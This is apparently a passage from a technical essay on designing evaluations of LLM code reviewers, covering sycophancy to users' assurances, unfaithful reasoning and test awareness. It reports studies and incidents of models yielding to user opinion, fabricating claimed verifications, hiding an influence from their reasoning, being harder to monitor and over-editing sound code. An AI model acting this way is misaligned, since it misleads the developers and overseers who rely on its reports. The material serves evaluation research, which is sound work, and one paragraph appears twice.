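In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) found an even stronger effect with code smells, which are signs of poor design, such as a class that does too much. They told two small open models that the code had passed static analysis with no warnings, and recall fell to between 0% and 18%, depending on the model and the kind of smell. But they also told the models to answer "none", so the result is weak evidence about trust in tools, because the models may just have been following instructions.

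### Telling the model to be suspicious

*Trusting the Tool* tested several ways to keep models from believing assurances too easily. One prompt told the model to treat every note as an unverified claim and to quote the relevant code before relying on it. Recall under false assurances rose by 11 points, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Printing the text of the cited line next to the note had no effect, even though the text contradicted the note.

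Relabeling each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised recall under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but the researchers had chosen this wording as the best of four on the same functions. When they repeated the test on new functions, recall rose only from 38% to 45%, and the gain was no longer significant. Other wordings found to improve a model's code review will probably also help less on new code.

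Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. In the first request, the model compared each claim with the code and quoted the line that settled it. In the second, it reviewed the function with the refuted claims marked as contradicted by the code. On new functions, this raised the recall of DeepSeek's flash model from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, without reducing accuracy when they were true. Qwen Plus's recall rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. The method doubles the number of requests, but the first produces only a short list of results.

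Unlike a demand for suspicion, the separate step requires the model to return a result and a quotation for every claim, so it can't accept one in passing. Fahad and colleagues also had some success with an improved prompt that labeled the user's statement as unverified and made the model go through a checklist of visible features before reaching a verdict. Recall recovered to between 35% and 63%. But for one type of smell, Qwen's precision was only 18%, about what it would have achieved by flagging code at random, so the checklist didn't always make a model better at distinguishing code with a smell from code without one.

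### Naming one check

A short instruction can name a definite action. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) studied agents that use software tools to process healthcare cases, for example by preparing a request for an insurer to approve a treatment. The weaker open models often took an action, such as saving a form, without confirming that it had worked. Johnson and Naimi added one sentence telling the agent to re-read everything it wrote to the system and confirm that the change had been saved.

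They compared this sentence with a general operating procedure of about 5,200 characters and a condensed version of about 1,200. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent met.

| Addition to the prompt | Average score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.431 | 2 of 20 |
| One verification sentence | 0.590 | 4 of 20 |
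| Full procedure | 0.393 | 1 of 20 |
| Condensed procedure | 0.478 | 2 of 20 |

This result is suggestive at best, since it comes from only 20 tasks with one attempt at each. A paired test of the verification sentence gave a p-value of about 0.75, so the gain could easily be luck. Elsewhere, the long procedure raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from 24% to 40% on one type of task, which is evidence against a general rule that shorter instructions are better.

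The tasks were not code reviews. Re-reading a saved form shows clearly whether the change is there, but a reviewer who re-reads a function may overlook the same flaw twice. The closest equivalent for `set_name` would be an instruction to test every length limit at its exact value, which would expose the flaw even if nobody suspected it.

The sentence had a good chance of helping because it addressed a step the agents were known to skip. Johnson and Naimi found that in one group of tasks, more effort, longer thinking, worked examples and debate between agents fixed none of the failures where an agent had already read the relevant evidence and still made the wrong decision. This fits Hallie's advice on when to raise effort and when to switch to a more capable model.

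Kilo gives similar advice for code review. GLM-5.2 kept missing that archived tasks still appeared in searches, exports and the list of overdue work, so Kilo suggests asking whether all three filter tasks the same way. Kilo didn't report testing that question. A fair test would need new programs as well as the one that inspired the question. It would also need some programs that already filter tasks consistently, to see whether the model reports a problem anyway.

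## Telling careful checking from reassurance in an evaluation

To find out whether a stakes statement makes a model more careful, an evaluator has to measure how often the model flags faulty functions, whether it checked anything, and whether it would have given the same verdict to a user who hoped for a different one. None of the experiments so far measured all three at once, but most parts of such an evaluation have a precedent.

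### Faulty and fixed versions of the same function

The evaluation starts with 100 functions that contain a known fault, and the same 100 functions after a developer repaired them. Without the repaired versions, a model that had only become more likely to flag code would seem better at finding faults. Unrelated correct functions would be a weaker control, because a model might recognize them by their length or style, whereas the two versions of `set_name`, for example, differ by a single `=`.

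A verdict should get credit only if the model names the right fault in the right place, because otherwise a lucky guess counts as a detection. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, scored ten models in roughly this way. For each of 114 published vulnerabilities, they gave each model the vulnerable code, the patched code and related parts of the program. The model had to give a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 compared that cause with one that human experts had verified. If a model correctly called the code vulnerable but gave the wrong cause, it counted as a miss.

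Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong reasoning. Under a basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but identified the actual cause in fewer than 10%. Correct verdicts came with wrong reasoning partly because the models hardly beat chance. Half the samples were vulnerable, and only 52.5% of the 4,560 verdicts were correct. A model that guesses on such a set will often be right without valid reasoning.

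Lu and colleagues counted a verdict as correct when a model flagged patched code but showed in its explanation that it understood the repair. This scoring rule makes sense in a study of understanding, but it would be a mistake in a study of stakes, because a developer would still receive a false alarm.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts read what four models wrote about 64 pairs of functions. The vulnerable version in each pair used memory after releasing it.

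| Model | Correct verdicts | Right type of flaw named | Fixed functions flagged | Both versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the published table doesn't support that figure. The closest number in the table is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's claims about outside facts, such as known vulnerabilities, that were wrong. The low rates in the third column are better evidence that a correct verdict is a poor indicator of whether the model found the flaw.

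Familiar-looking code can also inflate scores. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs by renaming variables, adding code that never runs and making similar changes that didn't affect the programs' behavior. With the basic prompt, the models' average score for finding and explaining the flaw fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100. An evaluator can guard against this by rewriting both versions of each function in the same way, or by choosing faults that became known after the model's training ended.

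### Stakes and opinions in separate sentences

Each function appears in six prompts. Three include the breach warning and three don't, and within each set the user gives no opinion, writes "I am sure it is fine", or writes "I suspect a bug". If the evaluator varied only the warning, they couldn't tell whether a model was responding to the risk of a breach or to a hint that the user expected bad news.

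The evaluator assigns the user's opinions without regard to whether the function is faulty, so over the whole test they are not evidence either way. The model has no access to this information, so a small shift towards the user's view may be reasonable if it has only read the code. But once it has run a test in which the program writes past the end of an array, the user's confidence should not affect its report. The clearest sign of sycophancy is therefore a failed test in the log followed by a report that the code is safe.

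In a study of code smells by Fahad and colleagues, the user claimed to be "100% confident that this code is perfectly clean" and asked the model to confirm it. Across the study's misleading prompts, the models changed up to 72% of their decisions, and by one measure they agreed with the prompt more than 90% of the time. These prompts all dictated the answer "none", and no user claimed to see a smell in clean code. About four in five samples were clean, so a model that always agreed with the user would have been right most of the time, and its overall accuracy would have hidden the sycophancy.

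Shahriar and colleagues left out stated opinions because users don't normally express them in automated review pipelines, though a developer typing a request into a coding assistant is more likely to. They found that reassuring cues add up, which is another reason to vary each cue separately. When they combined forged details about a code change with an invented scan report, a model missed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

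A request can also imply an opinion. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studied coding agents that received repeated requests to improve code and found that they kept editing code that was already sound. None declined on the first turns, and before stopping, even the most restrained agent had changed an amount of code about eight times the size of the original codebase. A review prompt should therefore offer "no fault found" as an ordinary answer.

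None of them declined on the first turns, and even the most restrained one had changed an amount of code about eight times the size of the original codebase before it stopped. A review prompt should therefore offer "no fault found" as an ordinary answer.

The seventh prompt asks for effort without stating stakes or an opinion. It is a positive control, as an effort request was in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks. If the model correctly names more faults with this prompt but not with the breach warning, the warning didn't fail just because the functions were too hard for any prompt to help. A general effort request improved essays but may not help with code, so a safer control also names a relevant check, such as testing every length limit at its exact value.

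### Repeated runs and blind judges

If a model catches each of the 100 faulty functions half the time under either of two prompts, the measured difference in catch rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with one run per function under each prompt. Ten runs per function reduce it to about 2 points, but they don't make up for testing a narrow range of functions.

Seven prompts, 200 functions and ten runs make 14,000 reviews. That is a realistic number, since *Trusting the Tool* reports 16,572.

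Whoever judges the reports should not know which prompt produced them. A judge who knows that the prompt warned of a breach may read the report more generously. A report can also reveal the prompt by mentioning the risk of a breach, so the evaluator first reduces each report to a location, a fault and an input that triggers the fault. This also keeps judges from giving a report credit for its length.

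The model that judges the explanations needs testing too. Lu and colleagues had experts check a sample of GPT-5's judgments. The experts disagreed with 9% of its judgments that an explanation was wrong and 1.5% of its judgments that an explanation was right. If those rates hold for all the correct verdicts, correcting for them lowers the share with wrong reasoning only from 30% to about 29%.

Hu and colleagues tested judges by having a model record its reasoning in a fixed form, with an entry for each memory operation, and then planting errors in the forms. GPT-4.1 caught 86% to 100% of the errors that made a form's verdict contradict the rest of it, depending on the type of vulnerability. It caught between none and half of the errors that broke the order of the memory operations. A program with fixed rules caught every error of both kinds. So evaluators should use a language model to judge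 only what rules can't settle, and they should know how often it misses errors.

### Checks claimed and checks logged

A model can name the right fault and still describe checks it never ran. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post discussing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the blogger thezvi lists cases in which Claude said it was watching pull requests when it wasn't, or fabricated a verification. These are single incidents, so we can't tell from them how common such claims are.

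To measure that, the evaluator gives the model tools, records every call, and compares each check in the report with the record:

- If the record contains the check and the same result, the claim is supported.
- If the record contains the check but a different result, the claim is false.
- If the record doesn't contain a check that would have needed a tool, the model made it up.

Some claims, such as "I traced every path," describe work that leaves no record. The evaluator should count these claims separately and credit them only if the report adds something testable, such as that `buf` holds 64 bytes and `strcpy` writes 65.

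A model can also run checks that tell it nothing new. If it opens the same unchanged file three times, the log shows three calls, but the model learns nothing from the last two. To identify useful tests, the evaluator can rerun each of the model's tests on both versions of the matched code. With a memory checker switched on, a test that passes a 64-character name to `set_name` fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. A test with a 10-character name passes on both, so it can't reveal the fault.

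A completed checklist doesn't show that a model reviewed the code carefully, and working through one may even encourage reassurance. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, a DeepSeek model judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs. When it received facts about the code as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right because it called more functions safe. Thirty pairs are too few to settle whether checklists have this effect.

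### Four reviewers compared

In the invented example below, four reviewers behave identically under the plain request but respond differently to the breach warning. The checker runs more tests, while the flagger only becomes more willing to call code faulty. The yielder ignores the warning and follows the user's opinion. The report writer does the same work and writes a longer description of it. In the last two rows, the user adds an opinion to the warning. Each cell gives the number of faulty functions flagged, then the number of fixed functions flagged.

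| | Plain request, all four | Checker, warned | Flagger, warned | Yielder, warned | Report writer, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions flagged, of 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Right fault in the right place, of 100 | 45 | 72 | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| Fixed functions flagged, of 100 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Checks logged per function | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks claimed per function | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
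| Words per report | 200 | 260 | 220 | 200 | 600 |
| "I am sure it is fine" | | 80 and 30 | 80 and 60 | 25 and 10 | 60 and 40 |
| "I suspect a bug" | | 80 and 30 | 80 and 60 | 80 and 60 | 60 and 40 |

An evaluator who counted only flagged faulty functions would rate the checker and the flagger equally, while one who counted the checks described in the reports would rank the report writer first. Any two of the reviewers are similar on some measure and different on another.

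| Pair | Alike on | Told apart by |
|---|---|---|
| Checker and flagger | Faulty functions flagged (80 each) | Fixed functions flagged (30 and 60) |
| Checker and yielder | Faulty functions flagged when the user suspects a bug (80 each) | Faulty functions flagged when the user is sure (80 and 25) |
| Checker and report writer | Many checks claimed (5 and 6) | Checks logged (5 and 2) |
| Flagger and yielder | Both rates when the user suspects a bug (80 and 60) | Fixed functions flagged with no opinion (60 and 40) |
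| Flagger and report writer | Checks logged (2 each) | Fixed functions flagged (60 and 40) |
| Yielder and report writer | All verdicts with no opinion | Faulty functions flagged when the user is sure (25 and 60) |

Stakes and opinions need separate sentences. If every warning came with "I suspect a bug", the flagger and the yielder would give the same verdicts.

Discrimination (d′) can't separate these two either. It is 0.51 under the plain request, 0.59 for the warned flagger and 0.61 for the yielder when the user is sure. By that measure the yielder has improved slightly, although it now misses 75 of the 100 faults. A reviewer that yields to the user changes its threshold, much as a flagger does, but in whichever direction the user prefers.

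Suppose the effort request leads each of the four reviewers to name 65 faults correctly, with 35 false alarms. This would show that the flagger, the yielder and the report writer could have done better, but the warning did not get them to. If these three had stayed at 45 correct faults, the evaluator would have learned little from the warning's failure to improve their results.

Real models will mix these behaviors. A warning could lead the same model to run an extra test, flag more doubtful code and write a longer report, so the evaluator should publish all the measures instead of sorting each model into a type.

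### When one function in a hundred is faulty

Half of the functions in this test are faulty, which makes false alarms look cheaper than they are. If a share π of the code is faulty, a reviewer with recall R and false positive rate F has

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The warned flagger has the same recall (0.8) and false positive rate (0.6) as the reviewer under the alarming prompt in the earlier toy case, so its precision is again about 1.3% when 1% of the code is faulty. In 10,000 functions, the flagger and the checker would flag the same 80 faulty ones, but the flagger would also flag 5,940 sound ones and the checker only 2,970. The checker's precision would therefore be 2.6%.

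Both percentages are low, but the flagger's output takes about three times as much work per correctly named fault. If a developer needs ten minutes per flag, the flagger's output takes about 1,000 hours to examine and contains 47 correctly named faults, or 21 hours per fault. The checker's output takes about 510 hours and contains 72, or 7 hours per fault.

A reviewer with a recall of 0.8 would need a false positive rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be right. A test with 100 fixed functions is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the reviewer flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could be as high as 3%, and its precision in the larger collection could be as low as 21%. Ruling out a rate above 0.8% would take about 370 fixed functions with no false alarms.

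Freshly repaired functions also look more suspicious than most code. Hu and colleagues found that models often made the same reasoning errors on a vulnerable function and its patched version, probably because both contain the same alarming features. The false positive rate on ordinary code may therefore be lower. An evaluator who wants to predict developers' workload should add a random sample of ordinary functions, and keep the matched pairs to measure how well the model tells vulnerable functions from patched ones.

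### Whether written reasoning can settle the matter

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether the user's opinion influenced it, because the reasoning can leave that influence out. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, measured how often this happens. They gave 15 open models tasks on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with clues about the user's preferences. A clue might describe the user's politics outright or leave the model to infer them from emails. Clues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

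Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each response in two separate steps. It read the final answer without the reasoning and decided whether the answer followed the user's preference. It then read the reasoning without the answer and decided whether the model had stated an intention to tailor its response. Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. If f is the share of answers that follow the preference and v is the share of those whose reasoning admits it, then

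unmentioned influence = f × (1 − v).

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions its influence in 60% of those cases, the influence goes unmentioned in 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

The measure probably overstates influence somewhat, because each task had two sides and an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the clue, but a model might still have leaned one way by chance.

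All 15 models mentioned the influence more often when the preference was explicit, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool. The rate of unmentioned influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools. In code review, the influence of "I am sure it is fine" would be easier to detect when the opinion is in the request than when it is in an old email or a ticket that an agent opens.

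More reasoning led some models to mention the influence more often, but not to resist it. In GPT-OSS-120B, going from medium to high effort made the reasoning about six times as long and reduced unmentioned influence by 5 to 12 points. The answers followed the user's preference about as often as before, so the reduction came mostly from more frequent mentions. Part of that increase may be an artifact, because longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to find a sentence that counts as a mention. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no consistent drop, but their effort settings also changed reasoning length much less.

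Instructions did not reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source, the gap between user and tool clues narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models hid more of the user message's influence, not because they hid less of the tools' influence.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect tailored answers. It gave a randomly chosen tailored answer a higher score than a randomly chosen untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the reasoning improved its performance by only one or two points when the clues were in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when they came from tools.

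Checking whether the reasoning is consistent is also little help in deciding which verdicts to trust. Hu and colleagues found errors in the models' structured reasoning about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. The check can still catch a false statement about the code.

An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by showing the model the same function with opposite opinions. If the verdict changes reliably over repeated runs, the opinion influenced it, whatever the model wrote. The model's reasoning is still useful for finding out how a mistake arose, but it may become less useful. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its latest flagship model is substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6.

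### Would a test make the model unusually careful?

A model that recognizes a test might check more carefully than it would in ordinary work. In the small model that Ahmed and colleagues tested, exam-like wording changed presentation more than substance, and it lengthened the reasoning even when the headings were in Urdu. But a current agent with tools might run more checks if it suspects a test.

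If the model took extra care under all seven prompts, every score would rise, but the differences between prompts could stay the same. The main danger is that a model already doing its best could not improve in response to the warning. The effort request also helps check for this, because if it improves the results, the model was not yet at its limit.

The objection is stronger if the breach warning itself makes the model suspect a test. A dramatic warning might lead the model to check harder for that reason, and the benefit could then disappear in everyday use. To address a similar problem, Gema and colleagues had the judge mark reasoning that showed awareness of a test. The rate of such reasoning stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models, but it reached 14% in Kimi K2.6 when the user's message stated the preference. Excluding those cases barely changed the main comparison.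 An evaluator of stakes statements could do the same, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Real faults from a project's history, mixed with a normal amount of sound code, would make the test less conspicuous. The test should also match how people will use the reviewer, because testing a model on other people's code can overstate how well it reviews its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real bug reports and rate them from 0 to 10. When a model saw its patch in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

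The model mainly became more lenient toward failing patches. Telling it that it had written the code was not enough to cause the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. The bias was weaker or absent when the patch came from another model or a person, so a test with a fixed set of planted bugs would miss most of it. The 99% is far better than the near-chance results on vulnerable and patched functions, perhaps because many failing patches were easier to spot than a missing `=`.

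An experiment in ordinary work would answer the objection most directly. A company could add the breach warning to a random half of its review requests and log the checks. Later, when faults had come to light, it could compare how many the reviews in each half had caught. The experiment would need a lot of code, since 10,000 functions with 1% faulty contain only 100 faults, or about 50 for each half.
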